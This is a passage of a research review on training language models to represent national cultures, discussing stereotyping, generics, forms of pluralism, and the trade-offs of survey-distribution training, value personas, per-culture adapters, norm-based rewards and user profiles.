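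The main argument against a model speaking for a culture is that the average may be wrong about the individual user. Blum gives the example of the school drop-out rate, which was higher among Latinos than in any other major US ethnic group when he wrote. A teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but she may reasonably watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier. Similarly, a chatbot could ask a Jordanian woman who is returning to work whether her family supports her, but it should not assume that she herself disapproves of working mothers.

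### Reporting a view, playing a role and adopting the view

Whether a model should speak for a culture depends on what it does with the majority's opinion. Suppose 60% of people in a country agree that children suffer when their mothers work for pay. A woman there posts that she has gone back to work after having a baby, and a stranger replies that her child needs a mother, not a salary, and that she should be ashamed. She reports the comment as abuse to the platform, which uses a language model as its moderator.

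The model could report the opinion by telling the platform's staff that about 60% of people surveyed in the country agree with the statement. Anyone can check that figure against the survey, and the report leaves the decision about the comment open.

A model could also answer as a member of the culture: "I strongly agree. A small child needs his mother at home." This role-play can help a novelist, or a woman who wants to rehearse a difficult conversation with her father-in-law, but it becomes a problem when someone mistakes it for testimony. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) discusses a podcast generated by Google's NotebookLM, in which one host mentions old films "your grandma might watch" and the other reacts as if remembering them. Between people, this would build rapport, but a language model has no grandmother or parents. Li and colleagues nevertheless trained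 CulturePark's models on first-person answers, such as one that calls "pleasing parents and elders" a sign of respect and love.

Finally, the model could adopt the view and leave the comment up because it expresses what most people in the country believe. But the survey does not show that most people would accept the comment. Many who think small children are better off with their mothers at home would still find it cruel to tell a stranger to be ashamed. Even if most people did accept the comment, that would not necessarily mean the platform should allow it, since rules against abuse exist partly to protect people from a hostile majority.

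The platform could skip the survey and ask local people directly whether the comment is abusive. Suppose it asks equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 30% of the men say yes. Only 45% overall would then call it abusive, so a model trained on the majority answer would leave up every comment like this one, although most women would have removed them. This would harm women inside the culture, especially those who work and say so in public, but nobody outside it.

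Li and colleagues defend culture-specific moderation by arguing that what is acceptable in one culture may be offensive in another. They are right that a moderator needs local knowledge, such as which words are slurs in Egypt. But a model can learn that without adopting the majority's opinion of working mothers. Li and colleagues trained moderators on opinions, which mixes local knowledge with the majority's views. This kind of training could make a majority's view of women the standard for what counts as an insult, even though nobody decided that it should be.

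The platform's own rules also come from a particular place, quite possibly California, so it is fair to object to imposing them without discussion. That is a good reason for the platform to publish its rule and debate it with people in the country, including the women the comments target, but a much weaker reason to let a survey average decide the matter inside a model, where nobody can see the decision or object to it.

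### When is a generalisation a stereotype?

Philosophers disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false. The answer determines whether people who build datasets can defend a statement against the charge of stereotyping by showing that it is accurate. A good test case is a sentence that GPT-4 extracted for CulturePark: "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success".

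For Blum, a stereotype is a false or misleading generalisation that a person holds on to despite evidence against it. A generalisation can mislead by suggesting that a trait is distinctive. If 60% of Swedes are honest, and so are 60% of people everywhere, "Swedes are honest" gives the wrong impression (Blum takes the example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer). The CulturePark sentence could mislead in the same way. Survey respondents said whether they wanted to make their parents proud, not whether they equated their parents' happiness with their own success, so their answers don't show how many Arabs would accept the sentence, or whether a larger share of Arabs than Americans would.

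Resistance to evidence is harder to apply to training data, because a sentence in a file can't respond to evidence. Blum imagines someone who grows up believing that Midwesterners are unfriendly, visits the Midwest, and drops the belief at once. That person held a false generalisation, but not a stereotype. The equivalent test for a model is a conversation. If an Arab user explains that she broke off contact with a violent father and has been happier since, and the model still advises her to seek his approval, it is doing what Blum objects to. Reading the training data would not have revealed this.

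Blum finds three moral faults in all stereotyping, even when the content is flattering. It keeps people from being seen as individuals. It also hides the variety within a group, which can harm people who don't fit the stereotype, as when teachers who expect Asian American students to do well overlook those who are struggling. Finally, it makes the group seem more foreign than it is. CulturePark's dialogues are especially prone to this last fault because they pair each delegate with an American whose culture is supposed to differ.

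In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that stereotypes can be true. Her main example is *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case about a law on children born abroad to unmarried parents. The law made it harder for American fathers than for American mothers to pass on citizenship. The government argued that mothers are more likely to form a close bond with a child. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted this as true and concluded, "This is not a stereotype". Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may hold for most people and still be an unacceptable basis for a law. Beeghly sides with O'Connor. She sees stereotypes as ideas that control how people see and treat a group, and she thinks true ones can do this too.

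On this account, the CulturePark sentence could still do harm even if 90% of Arabs endorsed it in a survey. A careers chatbot trained on it might steer Arab students towards jobs their parents would like, and students in the other 10% would get bad advice based on an accurate statistic. Beeghly's account also explains the moderator example better than Blum's does, because the 60% figure was correct and the harm came from using it to judge an individual case.

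But Beeghly argues in *What is a Stereotype?* that stereotyping is not wrong by definition, and her account counts "Grandparents are wise" as a stereotype. She also doesn't think that every case is wrong because it fails to treat someone as an individual. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* gives that objection a more limited role. Someone who calls a training sentence a stereotype in Beeghly's sense still has to say what harm it does.

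Like many sentences in cultural datasets, the CulturePark sentence is a generic, a generalisation without a word such as "most" or "some". *What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) points out that people accept "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. They may accept a generic about a group of people after hearing of a single case, then treat it as true of nearly everyone in the group. Counterexamples do little to change their minds, since an albino tiger doesn't refute "Tigers are striped".

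Generics also encourage people to think that a group shares a hidden nature. In an experiment that Wodak and colleagues describe, researchers showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of an invented people called Zarpies. Those who heard generics about Zarpies were more inclined to believe that something inside Zarpies caused their behavior. A chatbot that describes unfamiliar nations in generics could have the same effect on its readers.

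Some generics prescribe behavior rather than describe it, as when an adult tells a crying boy that "boys don't cry." The CulturePark sentence can be read either way, as a claim about what Arabs typically feel or about how a good Arab ought to feel. A model that learns the prescriptive reading could use the same sentence to tell an Arab user that she is falling short, and would then be adopting the view rather than reporting it.

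Adding a percentage only partly helps, because people often remember "most X do Y" as "X do Y". Researchers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues introduce CultureLLM with the statement that "Arabic culture believes that men are better political leaders than women", but many Arabs disagreed in the survey that the paper cites.

### Is a culture a list of facts?

These accounts all start from sentences about what a group believes. Zhou and colleagues question whether such sentences can capture a culture at all. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to position themselves and each other. On this view, culture is something people do together and change as they go.

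One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at. Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. The girls are arguing about who counts as properly Mexican, and by fighting over Spanish they make it matter more. A dataset might record only that Mexican American teenagers speak Spanish.

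Zhou and colleagues are especially critical of facts gathered from online discussion, which tend to take the form "In *this group*, *this belief* is widely accepted". When people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", the word marks them as Midwestern. "Midwesterners say pop" is a different kind of knowledge, held by people who talk about Midwesterners. Posts about culture shock contain this second kind, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods like CultureBank's can capture only stereotypes. Stereotypes can also persist after the facts change. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

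The criticism "only stereotypes" is weaker than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues use the word as the linguist William Labov did, for features of speech that people notice and comment on. Such a stereotype can be accurate, and people can easily give it up. CultureBank's entry on Norwegian children who eat sweets only on Saturdays would be a stereotype in this sense even if every family in Norway kept the custom. The argument is also weaker against survey data, because respondents describe their own opinions rather than their culture. The complaint about fixed lists and national borders still applies. In 28% of the 57 papers on culture and language technology that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the researchers acknowledged that their proxies were too coarse to show variation within a group.

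The usual reply is that a rough proxy is better than none, and Zhou and colleagues partly agree. They don't call the datasets useless, and they point out that companies were adapting software for other countries long before machine translation was any good. A shopping assistant can respect religious dietary laws, and an image generator can show the right banknotes, without a deep understanding of a culture. They recommend this approach, which they call localisation, because it makes developers specify the task and the audience. They suggest that for a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality.

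The argument that a rough proxy is better than none is stronger for facts such as currency than for opinions. A model that assumes pesos in Mexico will nearly always be right, but where a country splits 60–40 on working mothers, a model that assumes the majority view will be wrong about two users in five. A model can also ask the user instead of relying on a proxy, as the MBZUAI researchers recommend.

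### Which kind of pluralism does the training pursue?

Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism, or ways a model can accommodate disagreement. They name one of them, Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The table applies each form to the country where 60% agree that children suffer when their mothers work.

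| Form | What the model must do | Reply in the example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | cover all the reasonable answers to a question | sets out both views | false balance between strong and weak positions |
| Steerable | reflect a chosen attribute, such as a philosophy or a culture | "agree", if the attribute is the country | flattening the people who share the attribute |
| Distributional | give each answer as often as a chosen population does | "agree" in 60% of replies | repeating harmful views in proportion to their popularity |

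Culture-specific instruction data mostly serves steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. But steering works best when the attribute determines the answer. Utilitarianism often determines how a strict utilitarian answers a moral dilemma, but being Jordanian does not determine what a person thinks about working mothers. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this and suggest that when the attribute is a population, it may be necessary to use another approach, such as an Overton window.

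Zhang and colleagues, who made the argument about entrenched moral beliefs, combined steerable and distributional pluralism. They trained a separate model for each of eight countries on answers to the World Values Survey. If a share *s* of a country's respondents chose an option, that option received

*c* = round(*s* × *K*)

training examples, where *K* is the total for the question. The formula drops any option with a share below 1/(2*K*). They produced about 150,000 examples, which would be roughly 64 per question and country if they used all 294 questions. In that case only answers given by fewer than about 0.8% of people would disappear, so this data keeps nearly all of the recorded disagreement.

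Matching a population is right for simulating a survey, but it works badly for moderation. In the example where 45% of people found the comment abusive, the model would remove it 45% of the time, and two women who reported the same insult could get opposite decisions. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. For a general chatbot, choosing the population is a further problem.

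Overton pluralism suits someone who wants advice, because she can see what people disagree about, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with models trained for particular communities, and used a further model to summarise their outputs. A culture-specific model in this design contributes only one perspective to an answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

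### Who may speak for a community?

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of speaking for a culture unusually far by having their eight models negotiate. The models represented Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand, and each country stood for a wider cultural region. Pairs of models looked for a compromise on contentious questions, of which the researchers collected 457. In each round, a model proposed the principle that scored best on three measures: closeness to its original position, similarity to the other side's principles, and novelty, weighted 5:5:2. The negotiation ended when neither model could improve its score.

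In ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, the outcome drifted towards English-speaking values, while negotiated outcomes were closer to halfway between the two. But across all the pairs, only 56% of the ten basic values tracked were the same in a model's final position as in its first. The Thai model therefore made concessions in Thailand's name, although no Thai citizen had chosen it or told it what it could give up. A fair procedure between two models doesn't give either of them authority over anyone. The method could still help find compromises that actual Thais and Americans might consider.

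The survey cannot give a model the authority to speak for a culture. Its respondents represent their country statistically, because the researchers drew a national sample, but they are not delegates whom the country's people can instruct and replace. Someone who answered an interviewer's questions in 2018 agreed to be counted, but did not thereby agree that a model should argue on her behalf.

It is hard to find any case in which a community collectively agreed to let a model speak for it, though participation by individuals is easier to document. Contributors to Aya and *CARE* knew they were helping to make data for language models, but they spoke for themselves. *LIVS* (2025) involved communities more directly in a dataset for designing public spaces. Participants compared images on several criteria, which could bring out details such as ramps, and the researchers used these preferences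 to fine-tune a model. About half of the comparisons were neutral. *LIVS* interprets this as a sign of persistent tensions that no single, fixed alignment can resolve, though some of the pairs may have looked equally good.

Even if insiders participate, somebody has to choose which ones. A panel of local leaders might approve a moderator that leaves up abuse of working mothers, especially if the leaders are mostly men. Blum gives one reason to involve insiders anyway: people usually have a more varied picture of their own group than outsiders do.

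Communities may also want fewer capabilities than developers offer. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of German dialect speakers as evidence that people may want technology to understand their dialect but not to produce it.

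## Which changes reduce stereotyping, and what do they cost?

CultureBank's agreement values and NormAd's stories add detail to the training data but don't change the training method. Other researchers have changed what the model learns to predict, trained a separate adapter for each culture, or rewarded answers that fit a country's norms. Some have dropped cultural training and described the user in the prompt instead. Nearly all of these studies measured accuracy, but only one set out to measure stereotyping, and its measure has serious problems.

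### Learning the whole distribution

When interviewers asked people in Andorra how interested they were in politics, 15% said "very", 29% "somewhat", 28% "not very" and 28% "not at all". CultureLLM's format allows only one answer, so even the most common one, "somewhat", would leave out 71% of respondents. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict all four shares. Each option has a letter, and its predicted share is the probability that the model starts its reply with that letter. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted shares, which is 0 when they match.

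The table gives this loss for four possible predictions, next to the loss from training on "somewhat interested" alone. Lower is better in both columns.

| Predicted shares (very, somewhat, not very, not at all) | Loss with one answer | Loss with all four shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 | 1.92 |
| 5%, 85%, 5%, 5% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 15%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 1.24 | 0 |
| 25% each | 1.39 | 0.03 |

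Training on one answer pushes the model towards the first row, where nearly every Andorran is somewhat interested in politics. If the model is trained on all four shares instead, the first row is the worst prediction in the table. The last row then scores almost perfectly, but a model could make that prediction without knowing anything about Andorra.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared the two kinds of training. They used 3,229 questions from Pew surveys in the United States and the answers of 22 groups, such as Republicans and people living in the South. They tested Llama 2 7B on about 500 other questions and measured the Wasserstein distance between its predictions and the real answers.

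| Training data | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.173 |
| Each group's most common answer | 0.163 |
| 100 copies of each question, with answers in the real proportions | 0.107 |
| The full response distribution | 0.106 |
| For comparison: the same probability for every option | 0.178 |
| For comparison: a second sample of the same respondents | 0.031 |

Training on the most common answer barely helped, while training on the real proportions of answers cut the distance by more than a third. Presenting the proportions as repeated examples or as a single set of shares made little difference, which makes sense because the same model is ideal under both methods.

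The model's answers improved by similar amounts for all 22 groups. They also improved for groups it had not trained on, though less for some small ones, such as Orthodox Christians. The model learned to tell groups apart. After training, naming an education level in the prompt made the answers fit people with that level of education better, which it had not done before.

Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained for particular communities. It predicted a group's most common answer more often than a plain prompt did, but its predicted distributions were further from the real ones (0.285) than if it had given every option the same probability. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that Modular Pluralism relies on estimates of how common each community is, not on people's answers to each question. The paper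 also notes that few researchers have tried to train a model to match a distribution of human values.

Cao and colleagues' results are less encouraging about differences between countries. They trained seven models on World Values Survey (WVS) answers and scored the similarity between predicted and real distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. For one version of Llama 3 8B, training raised the average score from 0.613 to 0.823. When they put a randomly chosen wrong country in the test prompts, the trained model still scored 0.786, so more than four fifths of the gain did not depend on the country in the prompt. The model had mostly learned what survey answers look like in general. The models' predictions also varied less from country to country than the real answers do, both before and after training. Training on distributions can therefore leave between-culture erasure in place, even though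 it protects disagreement within a country.

The method needs a survey for every group, and it does worse on new topics. For a set of middle-income countries that Llama 3 had not been trained on, its similarity score was 0.890 on familiar questions and 0.784 on new ones. Cao and colleagues say their models can only predict survey answers, and they do not claim that a general chatbot trained this way would be less biased. Neither study tested whether a model changes its prediction when given information about an individual.

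When a user asks what people in a country think, a chatbot may be able to show their disagreement without any new training, by replying with percentages. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in which models matched people better when they wrote out the percentage for each option than when they answered the question repeatedly.

### Starting from real people's values

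After fine-tuning, the models in *Aligned but Flattened* gave nearly everyone the same answer. In the workshop paper *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) produced answers almost as varied as people's without training a model. They had a language model turn individual WVS respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short descriptions of each person's values. A second model then answered 35 other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its predictions for each country.

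The tests covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4, and ten countries. In most cases, these value personas gave more accurate national averages than prompts that stated only a country or only demographic facts such as age and education. The gains were largest for countries that models usually portray inaccurately, such as Ghana. Adding nationality made little difference to value personas but a large difference to demographic ones. This suggests that models infer less from nationality when the prompt describes a person's beliefs.

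The answers still varied less than people's, so the researchers added a correction. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, *T*, which flattens the probabilities but also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues multiply the flattened probabilities by a second factor,

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) · exp(*βr*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the model's probability for option *k*, *r*ₖ is the option's number, and a program chooses *β* so that the average stays where it was. Here is an invented example with *T* = 2:

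| | Strongly agree (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Strongly disagree (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 2% | 90% | 7% | 1% | 2.07 |
| Flattened only | 10% | 65% | 18% | 7% | 2.22 |
| Flattened and corrected | 14% | 68% | 14% | 4% | 2.07 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. After the correction, the models' answers were about as varied as people's.

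This is a good result for simulating a country, but it doesn't show much about how a model treats a person. The correction adds dissent without information about who dissents. If most women in a country disagreed with a statement and most men agreed, a model could match the overall spread by making both groups equally divided. Abels and colleagues warn that better national predictions do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. The method also needs individual survey answers from the country and a separate query for each persona, though most of the benefit came from fairly few personas.

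### One adapter for each culture

CultureLLM suggests that different cultures' answers may have interfered with each other in its single model, so Zhang and colleagues built CultureManager, a five-step system that keeps the cultures apart. They also wanted training data that suited each task better than survey opinions do.

1. GPT-4o reads some unlabelled examples of the task and writes web searches about it for each culture.
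2. A search program finds relevant pages, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture.
4. The researchers train one adapter per culture on these examples.
5. When a new text arrives, the model decides which culture it is most relevant to, and the program switches on that culture's adapter. If none fits, the model answers without an adapter.

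The tests covered five cultures, with two moderation tasks each. The table compares CultureManager with the best other method for each culture. The scores are average F1 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Culture | CultureManager | Best other method | What that method was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.2 | 56.6 | CultureLLM's data for all five cultures |
| Bengali | 51.5 | 49.3 | CultureLLM's data for all five cultures (tied with a prompt) |
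| Chinese | 49.6 | 36.4 | CultureLLM's data for all five cultures |
| Spanish | 54.7 | 55.1 | real labelled examples of each task |
| Turkish | 61.7 | 58.5 | CultureLLM's Turkish data |

CultureManager scored highest in four of the five cultures and on seven of the ten tasks. Its lead in Chinese came entirely from spam detection, where it scored 63.5 and the mixed CultureLLM adapter scored 37.3. The two were level on gender bias. Matching the data to the task may therefore have helped more than matching it to the culture. But practice with the task can't explain all of CultureManager's advantage, because it averaged 54.9 across the five cultures, while the models trained on real labelled examples averaged 45.2.

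Separate adapters do not stop a model from learning stereotypes, and may even make this easier, because each adapter learns from only one culture's examples. One German training example asks how important rules are in German companies and teaches the model to label this answer as true: "Rules and regulations are strictly followed and are a cornerstone of workplace behavior." No one checked the individual examples, and Zhang and colleagues argue that human review would make the method slower and harder to scale. On a Spanish task that involved recognising stereotypes in comments about immigration, CultureManager scored 51.4, below CultureLLM's 57.6. The researchers did not test the models' own answers for stereotypes.

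The router chose the right culture for more than 95% of the texts in most tasks, and was least accurate on spam. This was fairly easy because the moderation texts came from collections in five different languages. An English post by someone in Cairo would be harder to route. The router might send it to no adapter, and the model would then apply its mostly Western default.

Sending a text to the wrong adapter could do more harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the "OK" hand sign, which means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey. If the router sent an American post to the Turkish adapter, the moderator could remove a friendly message, and the opposite mistake could leave an insult up. The researchers measured how often the router was wrong but not how much harm its mistakes did. That harm may not always show in test scores, since the Spanish adapter trained on CultureLLM's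 data beat the Arabic one on Arabic tests.

Even a correct decision depends only on the text, so everyone who writes in Arabic gets the same adapter, whether they live in Morocco or Iraq and whether or not they agree with the norms it contains.

### Rewarding agreement with a country's norms

A model can also learn by trial and reward instead of copying example answers. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) started with WVS questions on which the most common answer differs between countries, and had GPT-4o pick those most closely tied to values, which left 62. For each question, they turned a country's most common answer into a norm, such as Iraq's norm that adult children have a duty to care for their parents.

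The researchers sorted the questions into eight groups, on subjects such as religion and gender roles. During training, Qwen2.5 3B answers questions from CultureLLM's data without seeing CultureLLM's answers. A program finds the country's norms in the closest group, and GPT-4o-mini compares the reply with them. The reply earns +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. The model writes several replies to each question, and a reply's advantage is

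*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight replies about caring for parents in Iraq. Five support the duty, two explain that Iraqi families differ and take no side, and one rejects the duty. If the judge scores these three kinds of reply 1, 0 and −1, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are 0.71 for supporting the duty, −0.71 for taking no side, and −2.12 for rejecting it. Training would make both the dissenting reply and the more informative neutral replies less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits this effect, but the reward is still highest when every reply supports the majority view.

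According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), strong optimisation can concentrate a model's replies on a few favourites and amplify majority views even when the reward allows for a wider range. CultureRL's reward contains no minority norms, so it does not allow for that range. The choice of questions could also exaggerate differences between cultures, because it leaves out everything on which the countries' majorities agree.

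The table gives average scores over nine countries for a single model trained on all of them.

| Test | Before training | Trained on CultureLLM's answers | CultureRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with WVS answers (higher is better) | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | 246 | 135 | 118 |
| Content moderation, F1 (higher is better) | 41.2 | 42.1 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did best on all three. But its distance of 118 from Hofstede's scores is still large, since guessing 50 for every score would give a distance of about 122.

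The model could match the WVS this closely and still have lost much of the variation in people's answers, even though the score compares whole distributions. The score is 100 × (1 − *J*), where *J* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 and is related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If 70% of a country agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees, a model that always answers "agree" scores 83, about the same as CultureRL's average. Zhao and colleagues did not separately measure whether the model lost variation.

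One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how the reward can lead to stereotyping. A question from the PRISM conversations is whether someone who has fully cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi version of CultureRL answers yes, giving as its reason that family is very important in Iraqi culture. The model trained on CultureLLM's answers calls the question complex and lists things to consider. Zhao and colleagues present the first reply as the better one. But people who cut off their families often have a reason, such as violence, and the first reply uses the majority's view to decide a case that the survey didn't cover.

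In a test with 100 such questions, GPT-4o usually chose CultureRL's replies, but its instructions included the country's norms, so it applied the same standard as the reward. The reward also contains errors. When the researchers labelled 101 replies by hand for Chinese norms, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs on 81%.

### Describing the user instead

Developers can skip cultural training and give a model a profile of the user instead. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps individuals or only makes the model's answers fit their group. Seven models answered 55 WVS questions on behalf of each of 1,000 survey respondents. The models had either no information about the person, a demographic profile, or a conversation between the person and a chatbot. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's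 own, averaged over all respondents.

They also measured how often a model's answers were closer to the centre of a person's group than that person's own answers were. The centre, *c*, is the group's median answer to each question. If *h* is the person's list of answers and *m* is the model's, the person counts as "homogenised" when

‖*m* − *c*‖ < ‖*h* − *c*‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. If another member of the group answered in place of the model, that member would be closer to the centre about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%. The table also gives the spread of the model's answers within a group, where 1 means they vary as much as people's.

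| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Homogenised, profile | Homogenised, conversation | Spread, profile | Spread, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
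| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but all five homogenised more people than the human baseline did. Qwen2.5 7B homogenised 69% of people even though the profiles made it less accurate.

A model might answer near the middle for every group. To check this, Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test. They randomly shuffled the group labels, so that a pensioner might count as under 30, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times for each model and each of six attributes, such as age and education. A result counted as significant if the real labels gave a higher rate than 95% of the shuffled ones. The results were significant for all six attributes in the five models that profiles had helped, for three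 in Qwen2.5 7B and for one in Llama 3.1 8B.

The test is good evidence that the five models' answers lean towards the person's own group, but it doesn't measure how strongly. If a rate of 81% fell only to 78% after shuffling, most of the shift would be towards a middle that all groups share.

The profile results show within-group compression more clearly than they show stereotyping. Under Zhong and colleagues' definition, a model stereotypes only if it disregards individual evidence, and a demographic profile contains almost none. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier, who found that demographic attributes explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Even the best possible guess from a profile will therefore usually be close to the group's centre.

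They also show little about national cultures, because the profiles named a continent but not a country. A Japanese and a Jordanian respondent would both appear as people from Asia.

### Does conversation help?

When a conversation replaced the profile, the average homogenisation rate fell from 66% to 44%, with a drop in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues think that a short label prompts a model to retrieve a group prototype, while the details of a conversation can override that prototype. The amount of conversation needed varied by model. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was about 80% after three turns and 24% after five, while Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70% throughout.

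But a model's answers can move away from the group's centre without moving closer to each person's own answer. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a ten-point scale and half answers 8, so the centre is 6. A model that answers 5 for the first half and 7 for the second distinguishes the two halves but homogenises 100% of the group, while a model that answers 1 for everybody homogenises no one.

The other results suggest that something like this happened. All five models that profiles had helped were less accurate with conversations than with profiles. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less accurate with conversations than when given no information about the user. In six of the seven models, answers for members of the same group also became more alike. The clearest benefit was that the differences between groups shrank in every model. This corrected an exaggeration in some models but left most understating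 the differences.

The conversations may explain why accuracy did not improve. GPT-5 played the users based on demographic profiles, not on the respondents' survey answers. The conversations were about careers and investments, so they contained no evidence of what the respondents thought about religion or politics. They did sometimes contain facts missing from the profiles. For example, one simulated user says he works in Serbia, but his profile lists only Europe as his place of residence. The conversation prompt was also the only one that included an instruction to adopt the user's perspective, so the fall in homogenisation can't be attributed to conversation alone.

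Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real PRISM conversations and four models. All four models' answers moved further from the group's centre, three of them clearly. This makes it less likely that GPT-5's role-play caused the whole effect, but the researchers did not check whether the answers moved closer to what those users believed.

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 received statements of the respondent's real values, such as a distrust of government, along with the profile, and the homogenisation rate rose from 81% to 93%. One suggested explanation is that the model took the values as further signs of the person's group. The measure may also count sensible guesses as homogenisation. A more direct test would use people whose known views differ from their group's, reveal some of those views in conversation, and check whether the model's other answers became more accurate.

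### The changes compared

| Change | What it protects | What it costs | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on whole distributions | disagreement within a group | a survey of every group; a model that only predicts survey answers | whether a chatbot trained this way adapts to individuals |
| Value personas with a correction | a country's average and its variety | individual survey data and many queries | whether the model attributes dissent to the right people |
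| One adapter per culture | each culture's data from interference by the others | a web search, an adapter and a routing decision | the harm from wrong routing; stereotypes in the models' answers |
| Rewarding agreement with norms | the majority's position | minority views, which earn no reward | how much variation within a country survives |
| A demographic profile | accuracy, in five of seven models | personal data; answers close to the group's centre | differences between countries |
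| Conversation history | against exaggerated differences between groups | accuracy, in the models that profiles helped | whether answers move towards a real user's views |
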